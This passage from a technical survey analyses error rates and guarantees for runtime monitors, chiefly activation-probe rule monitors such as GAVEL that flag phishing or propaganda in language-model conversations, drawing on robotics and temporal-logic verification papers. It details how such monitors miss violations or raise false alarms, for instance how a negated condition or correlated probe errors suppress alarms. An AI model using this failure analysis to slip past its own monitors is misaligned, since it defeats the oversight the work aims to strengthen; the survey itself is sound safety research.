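*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) makes the monitor tolerate small disturbances. For each training image, the method calculates the range of values that each monitored neuron could take if the input, or the output of an earlier layer, changed by up to Δ per entry. If the range crosses a neuron's threshold, the monitor accepts both "on" and "off" for that neuron. Cheng proves that an alarm then means no training image is within Δ of the new one.

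In a test with a vehicle on a laboratory track, this change cut the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor still detected unfamiliar conditions, such as darkness or ice on the track, about as often as before. Some other versions had no false alarms but rarely raised any alarm.

The proof works because "close to a training example" has an exact mathematical definition, which "the model is making a threat" lacks. A pattern monitor cannot replace a probe for threats, because threats may resemble the training examples and harmless text may not. It could run alongside the probe and warn when the activations are unlike those used to measure the probe's error rates.

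### Giving each score a range

If no fixed ε is available, a monitor can attach a range to each score and widen it when the score is less certain. *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ma, Stankovic and colleagues, 2021) introduces a logic for this, STL-U, and uses it to check forecasts of air quality and traffic. A neural network makes each forecast many times with random changes to its internal connections, and the spread of the results gives a bell curve for each future hour.

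The user chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, which sets the width of the range at each step. A forecast *strongly* satisfies a formula if every value in the ranges is acceptable, and *weakly* satisfies it if some value is. The monitor can calculate the highest confidence level at which the forecast still strongly satisfies the formula.

In the paper's worked example, the rule is "x is always above 8, and eventually below 10" over three steps. "Above 8" holds up to levels of 20%, 49% and 68% at the three steps, and "always" takes the lowest, 20%. "Eventually below 10" holds up to 55%. "And" takes the lower of the two values, so the whole rule holds up to 20%.

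The probability that the rule holds can be higher or lower than this 20%. The range at the first step is centred on the forecast, so a level of 20% means a 60% chance that x is above 8 (half of the bell curve plus half of the 20%). The chances for the other two steps are 74.5% and 84%. If the steps were independent, x would stay above 8 at all three steps with a probability of about 38%. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 18.5% to 60%.

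Another problem is that the definition of the ranges divides their width by the square root of the number of repeated forecasts. This is appropriate for estimating the average forecast but not for covering individual outcomes. With 100 repetitions, the ranges would be ten times too narrow to cover individual outcomes properly. The calculation of the highest confidence level leaves out this division, so it is inconsistent with the definition of the ranges.

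STL-U was still useful for choosing how to estimate uncertainty. Ma and colleagues used the logic's verdicts to tune their forecasts and compared the verdicts with what happened. The best F1 scores were 0.81 for air quality and 0.68 for traffic, compared with 0.65 and 0.51 for the best of the usual tuning methods.

A developer could apply the same idea to feature predicates by training many probes from different random starting points and measuring the spread of their scores. A wide spread would suggest a doubtful reading, but a narrow one would be less informative because probes trained on the same data can all learn the same wrong cue, such as the full stops that distinguished ChatGPT's texts from human ones.

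Even accurate ranges would have to be very wide to cover a whole conversation. If each of 500 tokens has a 95% range for one score, about 25 of the true values should fall outside their ranges. To keep the chance of even one doing so below 5%, without assuming the errors are independent, a developer would need a 99.99% range for every token.

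## How do error rates grow when a rule combines many features and tokens?

Even without a bound on the size of a probe's errors, a developer can measure how often they occur. Suppose that, on labelled conversations, a probe misses "Click/Enter" in 5% of phishing conversations and fires falsely in 2% of harmless ones. Rates like these bound the error rate of any rule that uses the concept. The tightness of the bound depends on whether errors in different features occur in the same conversations.

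### Bounds that hold without independence

The table gives the chance that all of n events happen, or that at least one does, when only their separate probabilities p₁, …, pₙ are known.

| Event | Lowest possible chance | Chance if independent | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All n happen | p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative | p₁ × … × pₙ | the smallest pᵢ |
| At least one happens | the largest pᵢ | 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ) | p₁ + … + pₙ, or 1 if that is larger |

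*Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* credits George Boole with the limits on the probability that at least one event occurs, and Maurice Fréchet with the proof that these limits are the best possible. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2021) show in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms* that the limits for "and" and "or" are also the best possible for conditional events, such as "the probe fires, given that the concept is present".

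If a rule joins three concepts with "and", and each probe misses its concept in 10% of real violations, the rule detects between 70% and 90% of violations. It needs all three probes to detect their concepts, and each probe misses ten out of every 100 violations. In the worst case, the probes miss thirty different violations, so the detection rate is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 = 0.70. In the best case, they all miss the same ten, and the rate is 0.90. If the misses are independent, the rate is 0.9³ = 0.729.

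With ten concepts, the lower bound on the detection rate is 0, because each probe could miss a different tenth of the violations. The rate would be 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 if the misses were independent and 0.90 if they overlapped fully. A detection guarantee based only on separate miss rates becomes vacuous once those rates add up to 1.

GAVEL's rules are too short for this to happen at such rates, since five join two conditions and four join three. LLMSymGuard's rule that required all 134 units detected nothing. In GAVEL, false firings build up in the "or" groups instead. The romance rule has a group of eight alternatives, and if each fires falsely in 2% of harmless conversations, the group fires falsely in up to 16%, or 15% if the errors are independent.

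Measuring how often particular features fail together narrows these ranges. Finding the tightest range from an arbitrary set of such measurements is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. But the phishing rule has only four features, which give 16 combinations of readings, so a computer can find its exact range almost instantly.

### When combining features reduces false alarms

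The phishing rule requires "Create Content" and at least one of three request concepts. Assume each of the four probes misses its concept in 5% of the conversations that contain it and fires falsely in 2% of those that don't.

| Conversation | Correct verdict | Wrong verdicts if errors are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, one kind of request | alarm | 9.6% | 5–10% |
| Phishing, all three kinds of request | alarm | 5.0% | 5–10% |
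| Harmless, no content creation, no request | no alarm | 0.12% | 0–2% |
| Harmless, content creation only | no alarm | 5.6% | 0–6% |
| Harmless, one kind of request only | no alarm | 1.9% | 0–2% |

In a harmless conversation with neither content creation nor a request, the rule raises a false alarm only if "Create Content" and at least one of the three request probes fire falsely. The probability is 2% for "Create Content" and 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% for the request probes, so the false-alarm rate is 0.02 × 0.059 = 0.12%, far below the 2% rate of a single probe. But if the user has asked for a poem, "Create Content" is present, and its probe detects it 95% of the time. The false-alarm rate is then 0.95 × 0.059 = 5.6%, almost three times that of a single probe.

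Most of the differences in the table come from how many features can change the verdict on their own. With neither condition present, no single mistake can cause an alarm. After content creation, falsely detecting any one of three requests can cause one, so the false alarm rate is about 3 × 2% = 6%. In a phishing conversation with one kind of request, missing either of two concepts hides the violation, so the miss rate is about 2 × 5% = 10%. These sums are close to the exact results because independent errors rarely occur together.

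Mathematicians study this question as the noise sensitivity of a Boolean function, or how often its output changes when each input has a small chance of flipping. Rules whose output changes whenever any single input flips are the most sensitive. For example, if each reading independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, the rule "an odd number of these ten features are present" would give the wrong answer 33% of the time. A rule that requires at least eight features is sensitive only when the count is close to eight.

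The rule's overall false-alarm rate also depends on what people use the model for. Suppose no harmless conversation contains a request. With the same probes, the average false-alarm rate is 1.2% if 20% of these conversations involve content creation and 4.5% if 80% do. This may be why GAVEL raised more false alarms on the collection of ordinary conversations with many writing requests.

### Long conversations

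A rate per conversation already covers everything that happens in the conversation, but a rate per token or per segment does not. GAVEL's probe reads segments of five tokens. Suppose one feature fires falsely on 0.1% of segments, and a harmless conversation has 400 segments, or 2,000 tokens if the segments don't overlap. The chance of at least one false firing is then:

- 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ = 33% if the errors are independent.
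- At most 400 × 0.001 = 40%, however the errors are related. This is the union bound.
- As low as 0.1%, if the errors all fall in the same few conversations.

At 1,000 segments the union bound reaches 100% and so guarantees nothing, while assuming independence gives 63%. The phishing rule has three request concepts, so once "Create Content" is on record, its bound on false alarms reaches 100% sooner, after 334 segments, or about 1,700 tokens. To guarantee that one feature fires falsely in at most 2% of 400-segment conversations, a developer would need a rate of one false firing per 20,000 segments.

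False firings affect fewer conversations when they are clustered. If they come in runs of ten, the same 0.1% rate affects at most 4% of conversations. GAVEL raised no false alarms on 500 harmless conversations related to phishing, so its request features probably fire falsely on far fewer than 0.1% of segments, or do so in clusters.

A false detection also persists, because GAVEL's presence vector works as a "has occurred" operator. A request falsely detected on the third segment can combine with real content creation hundreds of segments later. Requiring the concepts to occur within a shorter window limits this. Suppose "Create Content" and one request concept each fire falsely on 0.1% of segments, with all errors independent. Over 400 segments, both are falsely recorded in about 11% of conversations. If the rule requires them to occur within 20 segments of each other, the figure drops to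 at most 1.5%, but the rule misses any violation in which they are further apart.

A rule can also require repeated evidence. The feature with a 0.1% rate fires falsely 0.4 times per conversation on average. If the rule requires two firings, at most 20% of conversations can meet this requirement through false firings alone, because each of those conversations must contain at least two. This bound holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the rate would be 6%. However, the rule would miss a concept that appears on only one segment.

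### Repeated readings and negation

Repetition can make misses less likely, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a request lasts for five segments and the probe has a 30% chance of missing it in each one. If the errors are independent, the probe misses the request in all five only 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% of the time. But if a single cause makes the probe miss all five segments together, it misses the request 30% of the time. In that case, assuming independence would understate the miss rate by a factor of more than 100.

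*Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors* (Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2020) derives error rates for temporal rules from the error rates of the detectors they use. It uses a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, with a detector that reports once a second whether the pipeline is visible. One monitor raises an alarm if the vehicle loses the pipeline and does not find it again within a set time.

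That alarm requires an unbroken run of "not visible" reports, so one false sighting suppresses it. If 10% of reports during a real loss are false sightings and the time limit is ten seconds, the monitor misses 65% of real losses (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Cutting false sightings to 1% reduces the misses to 9.6%. The researchers had not expected the original rate to be so high. They suggest improving the detector and also changing the rule, for example to count the pipeline as lost if it is out of sight for two seconds out of three.

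A second monitor raises an alarm unless the detector registers the pipeline on every reading, so a single miss causes a false alarm. A 10% miss rate leads to false alarms 69% of the time, and a 1% miss rate leads to them 10.5% of the time.

Negation causes the same reversal in a rule over activations, such as the election rule with the added condition "and not neutral information". With a presence vector, that condition can also make the monitor miss propaganda. If "neutral information" fires falsely on 0.1% of segments, independently, the vector will record it in 33% of 400-segment propaganda conversations, and the monitor can't raise an alarm after that point.

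The calculations for the underwater vehicle were accurate when their assumptions held. Over 73 simulated missions, the calculated miss rates for the first monitor were typically within 1.5 percentage points of the true rates. Counting the monitor's own errors was about as accurate (1.3 points). With little data, the calculation was more accurate than counting, because ordinary detector errors are more common than the events the monitor looks for. The calculation could therefore help developers whose rules cover rare kinds of misuse.

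Ruchkin and colleagues then made the detector's errors persist over time, which broke the independence assumption. At the strongest settings, the calculated miss rate was more than 10 percentage points above the measured one. Overestimating misses is the safer mistake, and it happens for these two monitors because overlapping errors affect fewer verdicts. For a request that lasts five segments, the calculation instead underestimates the miss rate, which is dangerous.

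### Errors with a common cause

Developers often add detectors hoping that one will catch what another misses. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, bounds the chance that every detector misses the same danger. If detector j misses a fraction εⱼ of dangers, the chance that all of them miss is at most the smallest εⱼ, however their errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance is at most the product of the εⱼ.

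The third bound allows for a common cause, such as a kind of input that confuses every detector at once. Let this event have a probability of at most γ, and assume that whenever it is absent, the misses are independent and εⱼ limits each detector's miss rate. Then

P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) · ε₁ · … · εₙ.

The proof splits the dangers into two groups, those where the common cause is present and those where it is absent. We assume that every detector misses in the first group, and multiply the miss rates in the second.

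If three detectors each have a 10% miss rate and γ = 2%, the bound on their joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 2.1%, about twenty times the 0.1% that independence would give. With ten such detectors, the bound is still 2.0%. Adding detectors cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below 1% unless γ is below 1%.

For two detectors, Eslamimehr also gives an exact formula based on the correlation ρ between their misses:

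P(both miss) = ε₁ε₂ + ρ · √( ε₁(1 − ε₁) · ε₂(1 − ε₂) ).

If each misses 10% and the correlation is 0.3, they both miss 3.7% of dangers, compared with 1% under independence.

Eslamimehr warns that detectors fail together when they share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure. Features in a rule-based monitor usually share most of these. The bound assumes developers can measure γ, for instance by having testers attack the system. This is difficult because the estimate leaves out any common cause of failure that doesn't come up in testing. Developers can avoid estimating γ by counting the violations that every detector misses. If there are none in a random sample of 300 violations, developers can be 95% confident that the detectors would all miss the same violation less than 1% of the time, for violations of the kind sampled.

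Shared errors affect "and" rules differently. If the probes for a rule's conditions all miss the same violations, the rule misses fewer than if they missed different ones, but shared false firings cause more false alarms. In a harmless conversation with no content creation and no request, independent errors gave the phishing rule a false-alarm rate of 0.12%. If 0.5% of such conversations trigger both the "Create Content" probe and a request probe, the rate rises to 0.62%. That removes most of the benefit of requiring two conditions, although each probe may still appear to fire falsely only about 2% of the time.

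### Combining probabilities instead of verdicts

A monitor could also keep the scores as probabilities and combine those. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) does this for robots whose safety proofs depend on assumptions, such as where the robot starts and how it moves. One monitor per assumption estimates the probability that it holds. A composition function then combines the estimates into one confidence that all the assumptions hold. The simplest such function multiplies the estimates.

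The method depends on calibration, which means that events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest calibration errors of two monitors with outputs M₁ and M₂. The average calibration error of their product is at most

max( 4e₁e₂, √(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂ ),

where Var is the variance. With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.3, the bound is about 0.19. Even perfectly calibrated monitors would leave it at 0.09.

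A second theorem limits overconfidence. If the product is x, both assumptions hold with a probability of at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂), as long as x is larger than both errors. With errors of 0.05, this minimum is about 72% for a product of 0.9 and 20% for a product of 0.5.

Both theorems cover only two monitors. They require the two monitored assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known, and the combined confidence to add no information about either assumption beyond what its own monitor provides. The first theorem also requires that knowing the combined confidence does not increase either monitor's variance. The researchers say this last condition is hard to prove, but it held in all their experiments.

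Tests of the method used 2,002 simulated runs of a car that must climb a hill and 194 runs of an underwater vehicle. The table shows how well each monitor predicted whether a run would be safe.

| Monitor | AUC, car | Calibration error, car | AUC, vehicle | Calibration error, vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Second assumption only | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
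| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Every combination separated safe runs from unsafe ones better than either monitor alone. The product did well without data on how the monitors behave together, which logistic regression and the Bayesian method both require. Still, its confidence was off by 11 to 13 percentage points on average. Calibrating the monitors more cautiously removed the product's overconfidence for the vehicle but barely changed it for the car.

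For a rule such as GAVEL's, the combined confidence would be the probability of a violation instead of the probability of safety. The second theorem could then justify raising an alarm, since a product of 0.9 would mean that at least 72% of such alarms are correct. The theorem sets no upper limit on the probability of a violation, so it could not justify withholding an alarm. If two concepts tend to occur together, multiplying their probabilities understates the chance that both are present. A developer would also have to calibrate GAVEL's scores first. The two-monitor theorems do not cover GAVEL's three-condition rules or the hundreds of readings in a conversation.

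### Does a rule work like an ensemble?

Rozenfeld and colleagues ran GAVEL on four language models and found that smaller or weaker ones sometimes gave noisier activations. They write that the rule structure compensated for this "by acting as an ensemble". The classifiers in an ensemble all predict the same thing, so a majority can outvote one that is wrong, but the features in a rule mostly detect different things.

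The difference matters a great deal for misses. Suppose three features each have a 10% miss rate and a 10% false-firing rate, with independent errors:

| How the readings combine | Misses when all three concepts are present | False alarms when none is present |
|---|---|---|
| "And" | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| "Or" | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Only the majority vote reduces both kinds of error. "And" trades false alarms for misses, and "or" does the reverse.

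GAVEL's rules contain some redundancy. If a phishing message asks the reader to click a link and to supply personal information, the monitor can miss one of these requests and still raise the alarm. But if it misses "Create Content", it cannot raise the alarm, because the rule always requires that condition. A rule's detection rate therefore cannot exceed that of its least reliable required condition.

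The same limit also lets us infer a minimum detection rate for each condition from the rule's own rate. GAVEL detected 99% of racist conversations, so "Create Content", "Ethnoracial Identity" and the group "threaten or hate speech" must each have registered in at least 99% of them. These required conditions were hardly ever missing over a whole conversation, so the rule was not compensating for noise in them in that test. When the developers trained the probe on hidden states instead, the rule detected only 31%, probably because "Ethnoracial Identity" failed and the other two conditions could not make up for it.

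The claim is more plausible for false alarms, since an "and" rule can filter out isolated false firings. But the rules did not filter out all the extra noise in hidden states, which still led to far more false alarms than attention outputs did on general harmless conversations. For the four language models, GAVEL reports only an overall accuracy for each rule. Measuring how much the rules compensated would require each feature's error rates on the same conversations and how often the features failed together.

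## Does estimating the hidden state give a stronger guarantee?

A monitor can treat each reading as evidence about something it cannot observe, such as whether the model is writing a phishing message, and report the probability of a violation. This is more informative than an alarm alone, but calculating the probability with Bayes' rule requires knowing how common violations are and how the readings err.

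Suppose that 1% of conversations are violations, and that a detector raises an alarm for 90% of violations and 5% of harmless conversations. Out of 10,000 conversations, it would raise an alarm for 90 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 harmless conversations. The probability that an alarm indicates a violation is therefore 90/585, or about 15%.

Suppose a second detector with the same rates also raises an alarm. If the two detectors' errors are independent, both go off in 81 violations and about 25 harmless conversations, so the probability of a violation rises to 77%. If the second detector always goes off when the first does, its alarm adds no evidence.

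| How the second alarm relates to the first | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 77% |
| Half of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second; misses are independent | 25% |
| The second alarm always repeats the first | 15% |
| Nothing is known | 14% to 100% |

The detectors have the same individual error rates in every row, so the higher probability in the first row comes entirely from assuming independence. Features that read the same activations are unlikely to be independent.

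### Following a hidden state over time

A hidden Markov model (HMM) extends this calculation to a state that changes over time. It consists of the probability of starting in each state, the probability Aᵢⱼ of moving from state i to state j, and the probability bⱼ(y) of getting the reading y in state j. The next state depends only on the current one, and each reading depends only on the state at that step.

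The forward algorithm updates a weight f(j) for every state after each reading:

fₜ₊₁(j) = bⱼ(yₜ₊₁) · Σᵢ fₜ(i) Aᵢⱼ.

The sum predicts how likely the system is to have moved to state j, and the factor in front measures how likely the new reading is if the system is in that state. Dividing each weight by the total of all the weights gives the probability of each state.

Suppose the detector from the example reads every reply, and the probability of phishing is 15.4% after its first alarm. Before the next reply, a harmless conversation has a 1% chance of turning into phishing, and phishing has a 90% chance of continuing. The predicted probability of phishing at the next reply is 0.154 × 0.9 + 0.846 × 0.01 = 14.7%, and a second alarm raises it to 76%. If phishing had only a 50% chance of continuing, the probability after the second alarm would be 63%.

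Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues combined the forward algorithm with temporal rules in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (2011). They recorded only some of a program's events to save computing time. Their method turns the rule into a finite automaton, whose state summarizes the events so far, and tracks the probability of each pair of a system state and an automaton state. From any given automaton state, a recorded event determines the next one. For a gap in the record, the algorithm weights every possible event by its probability under the HMM.

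One of their rules for a Mars rover requires every command to succeed eventually, with no failure first. In their example model, a dispatched command has a 93% chance of producing a result, and 97% of results are successes. If the monitor observes the command and its dispatch but misses the next event, there is a 90% chance (0.93 × 0.97) that the command has succeeded, a 3% chance that it has failed, and a 7% chance that it is still pending.

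In a test on simulated rover logs, the researchers hid 47% of the events. They grouped the logs by estimated probability and compared each group's average estimate with the share of logs that satisfied the rule. The average difference was 2 percentage points, compared with 31 for a monitor that ignored the gaps. However, the conditions were favourable because the monitor knew where each gap was and which command it belonged to, and its HMM came from complete logs of the same simulator.

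The automaton treats every recorded event as correct, so the method handles missing events but not misread ones. To handle probe errors, a developer could make the true concepts part of the hidden state and let the automaton follow those instead of the readings:

fₜ₊₁(j, n) = bⱼ(yₜ₊₁) · Σ fₜ(i, m) Aᵢⱼ,

where the sum covers every system state i and every automaton state m that the concepts in j would turn into n. The phishing rule uses four concepts, which give 16 combinations, and its automaton has four states, so the monitor would store at most 64 numbers. The computation would be cheap, but the developer would still have to find the right values for A and b.

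### When some probabilities are unknown

Nobody knows the probability of a user's next message, especially if the user is trying to evade the monitor. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) allows for this by using a Markov decision process (MDP), which leaves some choices open and assigns probabilities only to what follows from them. In the paper's main example, a plane is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may or may not cross the runway, and the plane's perception system gives only a noisy position for the vehicle.

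Their monitor calculates the risk for every strategy σ that could determine the open choices, and reports the highest:

R(τ) = max over σ of Σ P_σ(π | τ) · r(π).

Here τ is the sequence of readings, π is a possible path of the hidden state, and r(π) is the danger of the state where the path ends. If the models of the world and the sensor are correct, the true risk is at most R(τ) under every strategy.

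Extending the forward algorithm to MDPs can require far too much memory. Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states for which the monitor has to keep 2ⁿ separate probability distributions. Dropping small probabilities can cause unbounded error, because an unlikely state may be the only one that could have produced the next reading. Their alternative takes polynomial time. It copies the model once for each reading and passes the result to a model checker. On an airport model with about 42,000 states, the extended forward algorithm timed out on all 50 test sequences before the 100th reading. The model checker handled all 50 and took 0.14 seconds on average for the 100th reading.

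An MDP monitor still needs exact values for the probabilities that are not open choices. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), Skurka, Junges and colleagues replace the transition probabilities with intervals learned from sampled runs. Their monitor reports the highest risk under any HMM that fits the intervals. They prove that it never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor would, as long as the true HMM fits the intervals.

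Suppose the two independent alarms each have a detection rate between 85% and 95% and a false-alarm rate between 3% and 8%. The probability of a violation is then between 53% and 91%. A cautious monitor reports 91%, which protects against underestimating the danger but produces more false alarms.

Skurka and colleagues assume that developers know all the possible states and which transitions between them can occur. Developers can get much of this knowledge from the laws of motion when the system is a vehicle, but no comparable laws exist for the order in which concepts appear in a conversation.

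### Proving a monitor correct in advance

A monitor doesn't have to calculate probabilities while it runs. In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, van der Maas and Junges (2025) build a finite automaton to use as the monitor. For sequences of readings up to a fixed length, it raises an alarm exactly when the readings make danger likely enough.

Their example is a car on a road with icy patches, whose sensor cannot distinguish ice from being off the road. From a dry stretch, the car next reaches ice with a probability of 0.9 and leaves the road with a probability of 0.1. From ice, it stays on ice or leaves the road with a probability of 0.25 each, and otherwise reaches a dry stretch. A car that has left the road stays off it. After "dry, icy, icy", there are three possibilities:

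- Ice both times: 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225.
- Ice, then off the road: 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225.
- Off the road both times: 0.1.

The probability that the car is off the road is therefore 0.325/0.55 = 59%. After "dry, icy" it is only 10%. With an alarm threshold of 25% and sequences of up to three readings, the correct monitor is an automaton that raises an alarm after two "icy" readings in a row.

For larger models, a learning algorithm proposes an automaton and a verifier searches for a sequence that the automaton gets wrong. Any such sequence goes back to the learning algorithm, and the process repeats until the verifier finds none. The resulting monitors are provably correct on as many as 10²² sequences. When random testing replaced the verifier, the monitors missed alarms on 6 of 38 benchmarks.

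The researchers also prove that checking whether a monitor is correct is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Even approximating the highest risk that a monitor overlooks is hard. Checking a monitor for the three-state road model took about 20 minutes for sequences of up to 25 readings, while a conversation can have hundreds of segments. "Correct" here means that the monitor agrees with the HMM, so a monitor can pass the check even if the HMM is wrong.

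### Predicting whether a rule will hold forever

Standard monitors never reach a verdict on some formulas, such as "always eventually p". *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites a collection of 97 formulas, 43 of which are of this kind. Fischer's monitor predicts "true" or "false" for such formulas and attaches a confidence score.

The monitor assumes that the system is a Markov chain with finitely many states, but it doesn't need to know the chain. It builds the chain that best explains the states seen so far, which contains only the transitions that have occurred. In that chain, Fischer proves, the formula holds with a probability of either 0 or 1, which gives the prediction. The prediction could be wrong if the system can still leave the loop of states it seems to have settled into. If every possible transition has a probability of at least p, and the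 system has left each state in the loop at least m times, the score is

(1/(1 − p))ᵐ.

With p = 0.01, the score is 2.7 after 100 visits and about 23,000 after 1,000. The score compares how well two kinds of chain explain the observations, so it isn't the probability that the prediction is right. Fischer proves that, with probability 1, the prediction eventually becomes correct and the score then grows without limit. If no minimum p is known, the score can only be 1, which is uninformative.

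This monitor needs less prior knowledge than the others, but it must observe every state exactly, so misread predicates break its assumptions. A language model's state also includes the whole conversation so far, which never repeats, so the count m would not grow. Using only the current predicates as the state would allow repeats, but those predicates alone do not determine what is likely to come next.

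### Carrying perception errors into a safety proof

Researchers have faced a similar problem with camera-equipped vehicles, whose control software acts on the output of an unreliable neural network. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each kind of object. In the paper's example, a car must stop before a crossing if a pedestrian is on the pavement, and must not stop otherwise.

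For each possible move of the car, the method adds up the probabilities of all the labels that would lead the controller to make it. This produces a Markov chain, and a model checker calculates the probability that the chain satisfies a temporal formula. For example, if the car has to brake at three steps in a row to stop, and the classifier recognises a pedestrian 90% of the time, the car stops with a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%. This assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the classifier instead recognised 90% of pedestrians at every step and the other 10% at none, the probability of stopping would be 90%.

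The matrix is an estimate. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates its error probabilities for a taxiing aircraft from 11,108 test samples. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence intervals instead of single numbers and has the model checker use the worst values inside them. The resulting guarantee is that, with 95% confidence over the training data, the system is safe with at least a stated probability. This is the same nested form as the guarantee for a fixed calibration set.

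In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The researchers divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. From the starting corner, they could guarantee only a 69% probability of success, although the agent succeeded in every test run in the unchanged environment. The guarantee depended heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, the guaranteed probability was 3.6% with tiles one unit wide and 99.98% with half-unit tiles. The main results also use half-unit tiles but range from 69% to 84%, and the paper doesn't explain why they are lower.

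The 95% confidence may also be overstated. The printed algorithm adjusts for the number of possible estimates within a tile but not for the number of tiles. It therefore seems to support 95% confidence for each tile separately, but the theorem requires the intervals for all 576 tiles to be correct at the same time.

### What a language model would need

For a rule over activations, the hidden state would be the set of concepts actually present. The transition model would describe how conversations move between these sets, and the error model would describe the probe readings that each set produces. The phishing rule's four concepts form 16 possible sets, so each model contains 16 × 15 = 240 separate probabilities. All 23 of GAVEL's concepts form more than 8 million possible sets. Estimating the probabilities directly would require conversations with correct labels for every segment, which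 GAVEL's developers did not collect.

The error model would also have to allow for mistakes that persist. An HMM can do this if its hidden state includes the cause of the mistakes, such as a misleading passage that often makes the probe fire falsely. The developer would then need to know how common such passages are and how long they last.

The closest attempt to learn a transition model is *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which covers agents. It records an agent's runs, describes each step with yes-or-no predicates and counts the transitions between the resulting states. In its household example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 transitions, or 17%. That many observations give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 23%. The monitor uses the learned model to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that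 probability is too low.

In tests with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, warning the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of its completed tasks. Stopping the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. These results don't depend on the paper's theorem, which bounds the error in the predicted probability once there is enough data. The amount needed grows with the square of a factor that reaches 10 to 100 million in the driving tests. For such cases, Wang and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that needs less data, but they trained each driving model on only 30 runs and do not claim to have certified the models.

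ProbGuard also treats every predicate as correct, so it has no error model. No published monitor appears to have learned both models for rules over activations.

If a developer has to guess how common violations are and whether the monitor's errors repeat, a wrong guess can make the monitor report high confidence in a wrong answer. If violations make up 0.1% of conversations instead of 1%, the probability of a violation after two independent alarms is 24%, not 77%. Repeated errors are worse, because a longer conversation provides more of them. At the 1% rate, a monitor that treats three copies of the same alarm as independent reports a probability of 98%, when the correct figure is still the 15% given by one alarm.

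A developer can detect this kind of mistake with the check that Stoller and colleagues used, which groups labelled conversations by their reported probability and counts the violations in each group. The check needs only one label per conversation. If only 15% of the conversations with a reported probability of 98% turn out to be violations, the developer can correct the reported figure without finding out which part of the model was wrong.

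## What can calibration data guarantee about false alarms and missed violations?

A developer with labelled conversations can also use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold directly, without modelling how concepts appear and disappear or modelling the probe's errors.

### One score for the whole conversation

The developer first reduces each conversation to one score for the whole rule, such as the final robustness value (0.31 for the parcel message). If nine rules run at once, the developer can use the largest of their values so that one threshold covers them all.

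For a target false-alarm rate α, the developer sorts the scores of n harmless conversations from lowest to highest and sets the threshold C to the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 conversations and a 5% target, k is 95, so C is the fifth-highest score. A new harmless conversation brings the number of scores to 100. Under exchangeability, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, and it causes an alarm only if it lands in the top five. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

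The 5% bound does not depend on how many features or tokens there are, provided that the calibration set has a similar mix of conversation lengths to the monitored traffic. False firings may cluster or share a cause, but the calibration conversations contain the same kinds of errors, so their scores already reflect them. A bound that adds up error probabilities across segments could reach 100% in a long conversation. Setting a separate threshold for each feature or token would again require adding up errors.

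The monitor can also check the rule's value after every token and stop the model at the first alarm. The phishing rule's value depends on the highest scores so far, so it never falls, and a conversation that ends below C was below C throughout. If a rule's value can fall, the developer can calibrate on the highest value it reaches in each conversation.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrated a monitor in this way. External models scored a language model's output as it was generated, and the monitor raised an alarm at the first score past the threshold. False-alarm rates stayed within their targets on maths solutions and two collections of harmful text.

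The detection rate depended on which scores the monitor used. With scores from a model trained to spot harm token by token, it caught nearly all harmful answers. With scores from Llama Guard, which had no such training, it caught fewer than 80% of successful attacks in conversations with human testers. On maths problems with a 30% false-alarm target, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong solutions using an external checker's scores, but only about half using the language model's own confidence in its tokens, which takes almost no computation to read.

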